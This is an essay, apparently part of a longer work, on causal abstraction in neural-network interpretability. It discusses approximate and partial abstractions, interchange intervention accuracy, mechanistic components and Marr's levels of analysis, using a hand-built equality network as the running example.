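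Checking whether swapped states fall within the natural range of activations matters more to the reductionist. Premise D restricted the six-step deduction to states the inputs produce. A deduction that needs a dormant direction to become active explains what happens in the experiment, but not how the network normally gets its answer. In the three-unit network, for instance, the weight on h2 contributes nothing to any ordinary run. The realist needs more than a natural-looking state, because a parasite feature can produce one. The geometric test comes closer to what the realist needs, since it requires that each group of ordinary inputs already lie in the region that gives its own answer. Stating the range and staying within it is enough for the license.

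Transfer to new inputs is the main requirement for a license, but it is weak evidence for vindication. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names, objects and sentence templates, and it still worked. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, a map used the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, to steer Llama's judgment of whether the sentence was positive. With new vocabulary, the map still made the intended judgment 37 times more likely relative to the other. A realist should therefore also ask for transfer to other uses of the variable. If Llama stores a carry, changing it should affect both the model's answer to the sum and its answer when asked whether the sum involves carrying. The reductionist would gain most from transfer between networks. A pragmatist can accept even a parasite feature for steering the answer, as long as it works on new sums.

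## What approximate and partial abstractions leave standing

Even with a sound map, a trained network seldom matches an algorithm on every swap. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) think that high-level models throughout science are also seldom exact. Their main example is a model of El Niño that uses one variable to summarize the winds over the equatorial Pacific and another to summarize the sea surface temperatures. Its predictions are informative but only roughly right. A circuit that describes a network only approximately may also explain some of what the network does, but how much depends on where and how the description is wrong.

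### Measuring the error

Exact abstraction requires the same result whether one translates upward after running the network or before running the circuit. Beckers and colleagues measure how far apart the results of these two routes are. For an intervention i, the error is

error(i) = d(τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i))),

where d is a distance between states of the high-level model. H is an approximate abstraction of L with error α (alpha) if the largest error over all the interventions is at most α. If α is 0, the abstraction is exact.

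The maximum is a demanding standard because a single bad intervention is enough to fail it. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define averages, for use when researchers know how probable each case is. Researchers can average over inputs, or over the different low-level ways of carrying out one high-level intervention. For example, someone could in theory heat a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A heater with a fan will almost never do this, so the case should get very little weight in the average.

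The researcher also has to choose d. For yes-or-no answers, the natural choice is 0 if the two routes agree and 1 if they don't. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explain in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that IIA belongs to this family of measures. IIA compares only outputs and averages over a sample of swaps, so the average error is 1 − IIA. If the researcher takes the maximum instead, a single failed swap makes the error 1.

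Researchers often simplify a model in several steps, and they would like small errors at each step to add up to a small total error. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that this can fail. In their example, a room's temperature depends on two air conditioners. The first step removes the influence of one air conditioner, and the second removes the influence of the other. The steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ, but their combined error is 1.52. With both air conditioners at their highest setting, the original model gives a 39 percent chance of a temperature above the lowest value, and the final model gives 0.01 percent.

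Rischel and Weichwald avoid the problem by using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which reflects how well an observer could tell from one result which of two models had produced it. They prove that with this measure, the combined error of two steps is never more than the sum of their separate errors. In the example, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and their combined error is 0.37.

Failure rates for swaps add up in the same way if every comparison uses the same swaps. If a program agrees with a network on 95 percent of them, and a circuit agrees with the program on 95 percent, the circuit agrees with the network on at least 90 percent. That minimum isn't guaranteed if the researchers tested each step on a different dataset.

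Beckers and colleagues also warn that approximating the low-level model before translating it can turn a small error in activations into a large error in the high-level model. In the hand-built network, rounding the last two weights from −0.99 to −1 changes no activation by more than 0.01 when the inputs are 0s and 1s, but it turns every "no" into a "yes".

### The same score for two different networks

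Suppose that the pair-comparing circuit has an IIA of 90 percent on each of two trained networks. In the first, one swap in ten fails, whatever kind of input the researchers look at. In the second, every swap works in four fifths of the cases, and the remaining fifth is at chance, which is 50 percent for a yes-or-no answer:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

The maximum error is 1 for both networks, so it doesn't distinguish them either. But the difference matters to anyone who relies on the circuit:

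| | First network | Second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IIA on all swaps | 90% | 90% |
| IIA on the good four fifths | 90% | 100% |
| IIA if half the swaps come from the bad fifth | 90% | 75% |
| Chance that ten independent swaps from the good part all work | 35% | 100% |

In the second network, the circuit can completely explain the answers in the good part, because the activations it summarizes make no further difference there, but it explains nothing in the bad part. The circuit is therefore a partial abstraction, fully autonomous but only in the good part.

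The circuit is an approximate abstraction of the first network. The network is deterministic, so something in its activations determines which swaps fail, and the circuit has no variable for it. Low-level detail therefore matters a little for every answer. The circuit gives reliable odds, but we can't be sure that B1 and B2 fully explain any particular answer.

A swap involves two inputs, which makes partial abstractions harder to recognize. If the circuit works only when both the base and the source come from a particular four fifths of the inputs, it works on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the swaps. If the rest succeed at a chance rate of 50 percent, the IIA is 82 percent. A researcher who sees only that figure might conclude that the circuit is generally unreliable, when it is perfect for most inputs. To discover this, the researcher has to break the score down by type of input, and it may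 take several guesses to find the type that matters.

### The hand-built network on other numbers

The hand-built network is a partial abstraction of the second kind once the inputs can be any numbers. On the input 200, 0, 1, 0, neither pair matches, so the circuit's answer is "yes". The two differences are 200 and 1, and the number that goes into the network's last ReLU is

|200 − 1| − 0.99 × (200 + 1) = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01,

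which means "no". With 199 in place of 200, the result is exactly 0 and the network answers "yes".

Such inputs are rare. If a tester draws each object at random between 0 and 1 and makes each pair match half the time, the network gives a wrong answer on about one in 600 inputs, an accuracy of 99.8 percent.

The circuit has no variable for the size of a difference, so it cannot explain these errors, but the weights can. If the last two weights are −w, the network goes wrong when the larger difference is more than (1 + w)/(1 − w) times the smaller one. That is 19 times for w = 0.9, 199 times for 0.99 and 1,999 times for 0.999. With w = 1 this kind of error disappears, but the network then answers "yes" even when exactly one pair matches. No value of w avoids both problems, so the errors come from the network's design rather than a poor choice of weights.

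The other known failure occurs when an experimenter sets both h1 and h2 to 1, and it comes from the map. The map labels the left pair as matching, but the network processes it as different. A better map would set B1 to 1 only if both units are 0. The two maps agree on every state that an input can produce, so interchange interventions can't distinguish them. With the better map, the circuit matches the network on all sixteen combinations of 0s and 1s in the four first-layer units.

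A new map repairs the second failure, but no map for B1 and B2 can repair the first, because the network gives the wrong answer to an ordinary input. The second failure doesn't matter for explaining the network's answers to ordinary inputs, but the original map could mislead someone who edits activations directly.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues try to turn an approximate abstraction into several partial ones. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes. They then used distributed alignment search to look in each of its twelve layers for seven possible intermediate results: each number alone, the sum of each pair, and the total.

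Each of the three numbers could be located separately up to layer 4, but only their total could be located by layer 11, with scores changing gradually in between. X + Y scored higher than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and so has access to X, but not Z, when it processes Y. The causal model with only the total scored perfectly in every layer, but it is trivial because it doesn't specify how the network computes the total.

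Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. That is plausible, but an intermediate IIA doesn't establish it, because a variable that works nine times out of ten on every input would produce the same kind of score.

Their solution is a combined causal model whose structure depends on the input. It might add X and Y first for some inputs and Y and Z first for others, and use no intermediate variable for the rest. They judge a combined model by its faithfulness, measured as IIA, and its strength, which is the number of inputs for which it has some internal structure. Strength trades off against faithfulness because each input given internal structure adds a chance of error. A model without internal structure can't be wrong about what happens inside the network, but it explains nothing. In experiments on arithmetic and Boolean logic,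 the combined models had greater strength at every level of faithfulness.

For the hand-built network, a combined model could use the circuit for some inputs and only the input-output rule for the rest. In the random test, where every difference is below 1, the model could use the circuit only for inputs in which each pair either matches or differs by at least 1/199. Every swap between these inputs works, and they make up about 99 percent of the total. Selecting inputs just because the network answers them correctly wouldn't be enough, since a swap can combine a difference of 200 from one input with a difference of 1 from another.

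This works because the boundary has a short description that also applies to new inputs. Researchers could also get a perfect score for the first of the two 90 percent networks by listing the inputs on which swaps failed and excluding them, but the list wouldn't predict whether swaps would work on a new input. A combination is therefore evidence of autonomy within a domain only if researchers fix the division before testing it on swaps they haven't used.

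### Whether the measures expose wrong explanations

An error measure is useful only if it goes up when the explanation is wrong. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with well-established high-level explanations. The systems include a gas of interacting particles, predators and prey, a gene network, the MOS 6502 processor, and a Transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, the researchers also wrote explanations they knew to be wrong.

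Only some of the measures that compare the effects of interventions reliably separated the right explanations from the wrong ones, and none of the measures based on prediction, correlation or information did. In six further experiments, each with a deliberately hidden flaw, IIA detected two of the flaws, while the researchers' own measure, causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six.

CAE is an average of the kind that Beckers and colleagues describe, with two additions that IIA lacks. It can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and it tests whether the units left out of the map matter by overwriting them with noise. Without the noise test, CAE missed two of the six flaws.

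This test requires more than exact abstraction does. In the hand-built network, noise in the dropped units k1 to k4 can change the answer, and the test would penalize the circuit for this even though the circuit is an exact abstraction on inputs of 0s and 1s. The researcher could avoid the penalty by grouping k1 to k4 with the output. Méloux and colleagues found a related side effect in an experiment about states that the system never reaches on its own. The noise sometimes pushed the system into such states even when the explanation was right, which raised the right explanation's error and made the wrong one harder to identify.

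They also measured how many interventions it takes to catch a rare error. They compiled Transformers that rank the numbers in a list, and compared each with a false explanation that fails only when the first number is the smallest, which happens one time in ten for a list of ten numbers. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. They concluded that an error on a share p of the inputs takes on the order of 1/p tests to detect, however large the network is. For the hand-built network, a tester would need about 1,800 random inputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong answer.

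These results are a good reason to require more than a high IIA. They are less informative about trained language models, because every system in the benchmark has a clean high-level explanation that the researchers could match to it by hand. Méloux and colleagues also accept that a map could achieve a low CAE because someone made it complicated enough.

### How much autonomy remains

One could argue that any exception destroys autonomy, because explaining why the hand-built network answers "no" to 200, 0, 1, 0 requires the weights.

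Fodor would answer that high-level laws normally have exceptions and that explaining them is the lower-level science's job. This seems right, since the weights are needed to explain the exception but add nothing to B1 and B2 as an account of why the input 1, 0, 1, 1 gets a "no". But a law with unlimited exceptions is empty, because any circuit would count as correct if every input on which it fails were an exception. The defender of autonomy therefore has to state the law's domain without mentioning the failures. For the hand-built network, the domain can be stated in terms of the inputs alone, and someone without access to the weights could find its boundary by trial and error. The weights are needed only to explain why the boundary lies at 199.

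A follower of Schaffner would instead adopt the corrected circuit, which applies the 199 rule to the sizes of the two differences. This circuit is exact for every input but no longer contains B1 and B2. Kepler's corrected law still relates the same distance and period, so it resembles the original law more closely than the corrected circuit resembles the original circuit.

Sometimes no correction of this kind exists. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a chain in which X1 determines X2 and X2 determines X3. Suppose the high-level model combines X1 and X3 into one variable and has another for X2. The combined variable affects X2 through X1, and X2 affects the combined variable through X3. No model without loops can represent this, so one would have to choose different variables, not just correct the equations.

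They also prove that in the constructive case, one can always make the abstraction exact by changing the low-level equations. Physicists do something similar when they treat the collisions between gas particles as frictionless. For a neural network, though, this means deriving the circuit from an altered network instead of the trained one, and a reductionist would still have to explain how the two differ.

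Geiger, Harding and Icard give reasons to keep a simple circuit even when a network departs from it on one input. Strictly speaking, the network implements a variant of the circuit with that exception built in. But the simpler circuit may predict more in the long run. It may also be the standard toward which a larger system corrects the network, and it lets us say that the network misrepresents that input.

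The corrected circuit supports the idea that autonomy comes in degrees. It still omits which object in a pair is larger, because that never affects the answer, but it can't omit the size of the difference. Some details are still irrelevant though another has become relevant, which is what Woodward means by partial autonomy. IIA instead measures how often the circuit's predictions are right. If the prediction is right 90 percent of the time for each of two low-level states that realize B1 = 0, the two states must lead to the same answer at least 80 percent of the time. This limits how often the difference between the states matters, but it doesn't identify the detail responsible, so nobody can add that detail to the explanation or mark off the cases where it is harmless.

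Some alignment researchers object to defining abstraction by the exact case and treating everything else as an approximation. They think abstractions are almost always leaky, meaning that details they were supposed to hide still affect the result, and that how they leak should be the main subject. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) likewise notes that abstractions rarely achieve perfect agreement. Other researchers accept that nearly every useful abstraction of a neural network will leak, but expect most of the exact theory to carry over with modest changes.

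The results so far support the second group only in part. Exact abstractions can be chained without loss, and approximate ones can be chained with a known limit on the error, but only under a suitable measure. If the error is small, two realizations of the same high-level value must have similar effects, though with yes-or-no answers the maximum error is never small unless it is zero. An approximate high-level model also can't always be replaced by an exact one with the same variables. Anyone defending a circuit with an IIA of 90 percent therefore can't just use a slightly weaker version of the arguments for exact abstraction, and first has to find out whether the failures are limited to an identifiable set of cases.

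## Levels of abstraction and levels of composition

"Level" has two meanings that are easy to confuse, and examples from the philosopher David Lewis happen to illustrate both. Lewis held that a cause must be distinct from its effect, so speaking a sentence doesn't cause speaking its first half, and speaking doesn't cause speaking loudly. The first half is part of the sentence, whereas speaking loudly is the same act described in more detail.

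In levels of composition, the lower items are working parts of the higher one. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, by Craver, Glennan and Povich, uses the example of a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. The activities of its neurons and muscles are parts of that movement, and the opening of channels and the flow of ions are parts of a neuron's firing. The three are mechanists, philosophers who hold that scientists explain such behavior by showing how organized parts produce it. They define levels relative to something the system does, so a mechanism is always a mechanism of some activity, such as the worm's backing up or feeding, and never of the worm as such.

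A higher level of abstraction describes the same thing in less detail. Luciano Floridi (2008) defines a level of abstraction by the features someone chooses to observe. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel (2013) point out that biologists often leave out the specifics of a mechanism's parts to show how the way the parts are organized produces the behavior.

Causal abstractions usually combine abstraction and composition. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, give the example of a petition on which 99 people vote. The detailed model has a variable for each voter and another for the total number of "yes" votes. The simpler model has a variable for the number of "yes" votes in each of three groups of 33 voters, and another for whether the total exceeds 49. Each group is composed of voters, and its count also omits who voted which way. The last variable has no members and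 only gives the total in less detail.

In the hand-built network, C indicates only whether y is above 0, so it involves no grouping. B1 groups two units and also omits which of them was active. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) separates these steps, using one function to group variables and another to merge values.

Going down a level of composition shows how the network compares the left pair, with h1 responding when the first object is larger and h2 when the second is. Going down a level of abstraction adds only that h1 was the active unit on this input.

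### Craver's test for a component

In 2007 Craver proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for whether something is a component of a mechanism. It has three conditions:

1. The item is part of the system.
2. Some change to the item changes what the system does.
3. Some change to what the system does changes the item.

A neuroscientist might inhibit some cells to see whether an animal can still perform a task, then give the animal the task and see whether the cells become active.

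The pair (h1, h2) passes the test. It is part of the network. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, its value is (1, 0) and the network answers "no". Overwriting the pair with (0, 0) changes the answer to "yes". Changing the input to 1, 1, 1, 1 also changes the answer to "yes", and it changes the pair's value to (0, 0).

However, h1 passes the test by itself, and so do k1 to k4, which have no counterpart among the circuit's variables. On the input 0, 0, 0, 1, for example, k3 is 0 and the answer is "no". Setting k3 to 1, a value it has on other inputs, changes the answer to "yes". Passing the test therefore shows that a unit affects the answer, while an abstraction also requires a group of units to affect it in the way that B1 does.

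The test does exclude some units. In the three-unit network that copies its input, the disconnected unit fails the second condition and the dormant unit fails the third.

Craver also required the interventions to meet Woodward's standard, so an intervention on the whole had to affect the parts only through the whole. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, repeat an earlier objection that such interventions are impossible. A whole can't change unless some part changes, so anything that changes the whole also affects a part directly. For instance, a new input to the network changes x1, which changes h1, which changes the answer. It doesn't reach h1 by first changing "the network's answering".

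In response, Craver and colleagues now describe a phenomenon as a process with a beginning and an end, and a component as something that lies causally between them. Three experiments together can establish this. For the pair (h1, h2), they are:

- Block the item: give the network 1, 0, 1, 1 but hold the pair at (0, 0). The answer changes from "no" to "yes".
- Stimulate the item: give the network 1, 1, 1, 1 but set the pair to (1, 0). The answer is "no".
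- Run the process normally: give the network 1, 0, 1, 1. The pair is at (1, 0) and the answer is "no".

The activity in the first two experiments must also be of the same kind as the activity in the third, and the ranges must overlap. Interchange interventions suit this requirement well because they set units to values those units have when the network processes other inputs.

Baumgartner and Casini object that this turns the relation between a mechanism and its components into ordinary causation. Tapping the worm's head changes the input to its behavior, but changing the behavior itself would require rewiring its brain. The objection matters less for a neural network, because a causal model already treats the steps from input to output as causes.

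Their other, more serious objection is that the revised test can show that something is a component but not that it isn't one. Craver and colleagues accept that the test can miss components. Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of blood plasma on its own, so removing one may have no visible effect. Similarly, removing a component of a language model may have no visible effect if the model has a backup route.

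### Whether a direction can be a part

In the "p and q" network, the rotated coordinate for p is 0.94·H1 + 0.34·H2. It meets Craver's second condition because raising it from 0 to 1 when q is 1 changes the output from "false" to "true". It also meets the third, because changing the input p changes the coordinate.

The first condition is harder to meet. The coordinate for q is −0.34·H1 + 0.94·H2, which uses the same two units as the coordinate for p, so removing the units that hold p also removes the ones that hold q. Similarly, the rotation for the trained equality network gives each pair relation eight dimensions, but both sets of eight can spread over the same sixteen units.

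The mechanist can reply that a part may do several things at once, as a loudspeaker can play two notes. Craver and colleagues distinguish entities from their activities, and they accept that some mechanisms, such as erosion on a riverbank, don't belong to any well-defined entity. H1 and H2 could then form a single part, and changes along the two directions could be two of its activities.

This extension is reasonable but far too permissive, because H1 alone also passes the test. When p = 0 and q = 1, setting H1 to 0.94, its value for p = 1 and q = 0, gives 0.94 + 0.94 − 1.8 = 0.08, which means "true". If the experimenter can choose any setting, every direction passes except the one along which H1 rises by exactly as much as H2 falls. The component test therefore can't single out p and q, and the researcher has to rely on the match with the high-level model.

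The disputed direction in the copying network also meets Craver's second and third conditions, although neither of its two units does. The requirement of matching activity can exclude the direction only if we apply it to the units, because after the swap the coordinate has a normal value but the dormant unit does not. A mechanist has good reason to apply it to the units, since they are the parts that carry out the computation.

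### What different definitions require of the parts

Lorenz and Tull, and also Englberger and Dhami, restate causal abstraction in category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. One can draw a causal model as a diagram whose wires stand for variables and whose boxes stand for the functions connecting them. Causal abstraction usually requires that translating before running the model give the same result as translating afterward. This requirement makes the abstraction map a natural transformation.

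Lorenz and Tull use this language to compare several definitions, which differ in how closely the network's parts have to correspond to the high-level model:

| Definition | What the low-level model must contain |
| --- | --- |
| Exact transformation | No particular part for each high-level variable |
| Constructive abstraction | A separate set of variables for each high-level variable |
| Interchange abstraction | The same, but tested only at values that inputs produce |
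| Distributed abstraction | Separate sets of variables after an invertible re-description |
| Mechanism-level abstraction | Separate sets of variables, and a diagram of low-level parts that carries out each high-level function |

The mechanism-level definition is the closest to what a mechanist wants. Lorenz and Tull prove that, for deterministic models such as neural networks, a constructive abstraction satisfies this definition if and only if the grouping of variables passes a test on the network's connections. To check the high-level variable B1, one traces the connections backward from its units, stopping at the units for its inputs, A1 and A2. The grouping fails if the trace reaches a unit that belongs to any other high-level variable.

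The grouping for the hand-built network passes. The trace from h1 and h2 leads only to x1 and x2. The trace from y goes through k1, k2, k3 and k4 and stops at the first layer. Those four units count as part of the mechanism that computes the circuit's final comparison.

A trained network will usually fail if all four objects connect to every unit in its first layer, because tracing back from B1's units then leads to x3, which belongs to A3. The circuit could still be a constructive abstraction if the third object never changed the value that those units represent. Rotating the layer would help only if it removed every influence of the third and fourth objects from B1's dimensions. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all interesting constructive abstractions are also mechanism-level ones, and densely connected networks seem likely to provide counterexamples.

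According to Lorenz and Tull, Englberger and Dhami's definition amounts to the mechanism-level one after a necessary correction. Englberger and Dhami distinguish three ways a network can hold concepts: in separate groups of neurons, in directions at right angles to each other, or in more directions than the layer has dimensions (superposition). For an example of superposition, suppose a plane holds three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart. Moving a distance of 1 along one direction lowers the reading along each of the others by 0.5, so an experimenter can't set the three independently.

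Superposed directions are even harder to count as parts than rotated ones, because no invertible re-description of the layer gives each direction its own coordinate. Englberger and Dhami describe training a sparse autoencoder as searching for another model in which each concept has its own variable. These variables are parts of the new model, but it doesn't follow that they are parts of the original network.

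### Whether the circuit is a sketch of a mechanism

Englberger and Dhami also treat a list of inputs and outputs as a causal model with two variables, which is an abstraction of the network. Behavior and mechanism are then two ends of a scale, with the circuit somewhere between them. Williams and colleagues likewise reject a sharp contrast between studying behavior and studying mechanisms. For example, errors in unusual cases can narrow down the possible mechanisms. Someone who saw the hand-built network answer "no" to 200, 0, 1, 0 and "yes" to 199, 0, 1, 0 could infer, without looking inside, that it uses the sizes of the differences.

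Williams and colleagues also argue that no single level is the mechanistic one. A neuron's firing is a simple activity in an explanation of how an animal moves, but it has a mechanism of its own, made of ion channels. They see no reason to treat the lower mechanism as more real or important, and they think interpretability researchers can therefore dismiss the charge that their field is reductionist.

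The argument works well for levels of composition, which the biological examples illustrate. An animal's movement and a neuron's firing are different phenomena, and each has its own explanation. But the circuit and the activations describe the same steps toward the same answer. Showing that a layer can be as good a component as a single neuron doesn't show that a less detailed account of the layer is autonomous.

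Many mechanists deny that it is. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver (2011) treat functional analysis, which explains an ability by dividing it into simpler ones, as a sketch of a mechanism. The sketch becomes a full explanation when researchers fill in the parts that carry out those simpler abilities. Worth Boone and Piccinini (2016) add that even an ideal mechanistic explanation leaves out some details. They can therefore accept that the circuit omits whether h1 or h2 was active. If mechanistic explanations are normally abstract, being abstract doesn't make the circuit a separate kind of explanation.

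A functionalist replies that an explanation can identify B1 by its role, whatever fills that role. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a similar suggestion about representation, on which the low-level state corresponding to B2 represents a match because it has the causes and effects that B2 has in the circuit. That state could be a neuron or a group of neurons, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested that it could also be a set of points in the space of a group's possible activations.

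This reply is stronger for trained networks. If a rotated layer matches the circuit on every swap, a mechanist who asks to have the parts filled in may get only the answer "this layer, for both relations", which adds little to the explanation of why the network said "no". By Woodward's standard of conditional irrelevance, the explanation was already complete in that respect.

A list of parts also needs an interpretation. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) notes that a diagram of a network's neurons and connections may mean nothing to an outsider. Someone has to specify, for example, that a variable stands for brightness and that its values 0 and 1 mean dark and bright. The circuit contributes this kind of information, which more detail about the weights wouldn't provide on its own.

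But the mechanist is right about breakdowns. Suppose H2 fails in the "p and q" network and stays at 0 when both inputs are 1. The coordinate for p falls from 1 to 0.56, and the coordinate for q from 1 to −0.20. A model that contains only p and q gives no reason to expect one fault to damage both. Explaining why it does requires knowing that p and q share the same units.

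## Marr's three levels restated as causal models

Cognitive scientists often organize their explanations by the three levels that Marr (1982) described in *Vision*. All three describe the same process in the same device, so they are levels of abstraction rather than composition. Causal abstraction can make much of this scheme precise, but not all of it.

### The cash register

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the highest of the three, one explains what the register computes and why. It adds prices, and the reason it doesn't multiply them is that only addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill:

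- Buying nothing costs nothing.
- The order of the goods makes no difference to the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately makes no difference either.
- Returning an item for a refund cancels its price.

Marr states that, as a matter of mathematics, these conditions define addition.

The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows to add them. Registers usually work with decimal digits, start at the right and carry when a sum exceeds 9. A binary register would reach the same totals by different steps. For example, adding 27 and 64 takes one carry in decimal and none in binary, where the sum is 11011 + 1000000 = 1011011.

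The implementation level is the algorithm's physical form. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a cash register made of wires and transistors. Marr also mentions a tic-tac-toe machine that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

### A chain of causal models

For the hierarchical equality task, the hand-built network can serve as the implementation level and the pair-comparing circuit as the algorithmic level. The computational level is then a causal model with two variables, X and Y. X holds all four objects, so it has sixteen possible values when each object is 0 or 1. Y is the answer, and its function f is a table that gives the correct answer for each value of X.

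This two-variable model is an abstraction of every algorithm that computes f. The abstraction maps X to the algorithm's inputs and Y to its output, and drops everything in between, so we only need to check interventions that fix X or Y. Fixing Y always gives the same result in both models. Fixing X at x gives the same result if and only if the algorithm outputs f(x). The abstraction is therefore exact whenever the algorithm outputs the correct value for every input. An interchange intervention on X replaces the whole base input with the source input, so IIA at this level is ordinary accuracy.

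On this reading, a description of behavior is the coarsest abstraction of a network that still distinguishes every input. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing AI consciousness, likewise equates Marr's computational level with the mapping from inputs to outputs. A coarser model could sort the sixteen inputs into those that call for "yes" and those that call for "no". That model would be exact but uninformative, because the inputs would already be grouped by the answer it predicts.

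### Composition and the number of levels

The chain holds together because abstractions compose. Let L be the network, M the circuit and H the two-variable model. Suppose that τ and ω translate states and interventions from L to M, and that σ (sigma) and ψ (psi) do the same from M to H. Then

σ(τ(Run(L_i))) = σ(Run(M_ω(i))) = Run(H_ψ(ω(i))).

The left-hand equality holds because M abstracts L, and the right-hand one because H abstracts M. Together they show that H abstracts L directly, as long as ψ covers every intervention that ω produces. Constructive abstractions also compose, because each variable in H is assigned all the units of the M variables it summarizes, and these sets still don't overlap. Englberger and Dhami use composition to treat causal models and the abstractions between them as a category.

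The theory allows more than three models in the chain. Even the step from the network to the circuit can be split into dropping units, combining them and merging values, which adds two intermediate models. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks. Adam is a more specific version of it, and a particular implementation of Adam also fixes details such as the learning rate.

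The models also cannot be ranked in a single order from low-level to high-level. There are seven more exact models above the circuit that leave A1 to A4 and the answer unchanged. One keeps only B1, one keeps only B2, and one keeps neither. The other four combine B1 and B2 into a single variable with two, three or four values. The model that keeps only B1 and the model whose one intermediate variable is "exactly one pair matches" are both abstractions of the circuit, but neither is an abstraction of the other. "The algorithmic level" therefore refers to a branching collection of models with no natural lower boundary.

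In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) listed four levels rather than three. The additional level, between the algorithm and the basic components, covered mechanisms such as adders and memories.

### Two algorithms with the same behavior

A left-only algorithm computes B1 and then, unlike the pair-comparing circuit, works out the answer in one step from B1, A3 and A4. Both have the same two-variable model, as does the circuit M*, which stores the left pair's relation without using it.

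If the base is 1, 0, 1, 0 and the source is 0, 0, 1, 1, the right answer to both is "yes", so a "no" after a swap can't be a copy of the source's answer.

| Value taken from the source | Both pairs | Left only | M* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | yes | yes | yes |
| Left pair's relation | no | no | yes |
| Right pair's relation | no | no such variable | no such variable |

Changing the left relation has no effect in M*, unlike in the other two. The left-only algorithm is always consistent with the circuit, but it has no counterpart to the last swap.

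Dropping B2 from the circuit leaves the left-only algorithm. Because abstractions compose, any network that implements the circuit also implements the left-only algorithm, so the trained network's near-perfect scores for both were compatible. Conversely, if no permitted map makes the left-only algorithm an abstraction of a network, there is no point in looking for the whole circuit.

Composition does not show that a network running the left-only algorithm lacks B2. A layered network has to carry the third and fourth objects forward until the final step. If a researcher groups the units that carry them, and counts the group as B2 = 1 when the two objects are equal, every swap will match the circuit even though the network has not compared the right pair. Swapping only the carried value of the third object can reveal this. The swap changes 1, 0, 1, 0 into a case where the right pair matches,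 and the answer becomes "no". If a network has already compared the pair and kept only the result, nothing at that layer stands for the third object alone. The BERT model that stored two words instead of their relation was like the left-only network.

### What the causal models leave out

The two-variable model specifies what a device computes but not why. An engineer could use the function f to check four transmitted bits for errors, because flipping any single bit changes the answer. A psychologist uses the same function to test for a judgment about relations. The same network, with the same input-output table, could do both jobs. Marr would still want a separate computational theory for each use. The two theories lead to different expectations about new cases, since the engineer's extends naturally to a fifth bit and the psychologist's to a third kind of object.

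Adding variables for the training data and the training objective to the causal model can recover part of the "why". This would explain how the network came to compute f, but not why f is the right function for the job, as Marr's conditions on a shopping bill do for addition. Addition would be right for a cash register even if its designer had chosen it by accident. People can also agree about a system's behavior but disagree about its purpose. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of language, which some researchers think is for structuring thought and others think is for communication.

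The causal models also leave out much of what Marr meant by representation. For him, a representation is a formal system that makes certain information explicit. The numerals 37 and 100101 stand for the same number, but decimal makes powers of ten easy to recognize, while binary does the same for powers of two. An invertible map connects the two forms. If a theory of implementation permits every such map, a register that stores its totals in binary also counts as storing decimal digits, so the theory can't distinguish two formats that Marr treated as different choices at the algorithmic level. Limiting the alignment maps can preserve the distinction, but Marr drew it because the format affects how easily a device can use the information.

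A causal model doesn't determine what its variables are about. The wiring of a cash register, for example, doesn't determine that its numbers represent prices. Geiger, Harding and Icard can assign the content "these two faces have the same expression" to B2 only because they assume that the inputs and outputs already have content.

### How independent the levels are

Marr thought the three levels were "coupled, but only loosely", and that explaining each raises issues largely independent of the other two. In his 1976 paper, he wrote that the problem determines the computation, the hardware strongly determines the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both the computation and the available mechanisms. For example, someone computing a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, would use one algorithm with fast digital memory and another with a laser and photographic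 plates.

A researcher can check the two-variable model just by running the network. Verifying the circuit also requires mapping its variables to the network's activations and intervening on those activations, so researchers cannot confirm the algorithmic claim at the algorithmic level alone.

Marr could reply that behavior often distinguishes between algorithms, because different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Experiments on human perception convinced him and Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for stereo vision, and similar experiments provided the best evidence that their second was roughly right. Behavioral evidence can distinguish algorithms that make different errors or take different amounts of time, but it can't distinguish two that agree on every input if we observe only their answers.

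His claim is more plausible for inventing explanations than for confirming them. Psychologists came up with the pair-comparing algorithm without knowing anything about ReLU units. Because abstractions compose, once someone has shown that the circuit abstracts the network, anyone can study the left-only algorithm or the two-variable model using the circuit alone. Programmers can ignore the hardware in a similar way because engineers have designed and tested the chips to execute their instructions. A cash register comes with this assurance, whereas researchers have to establish it for a trained network.

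### Applying the levels to language models

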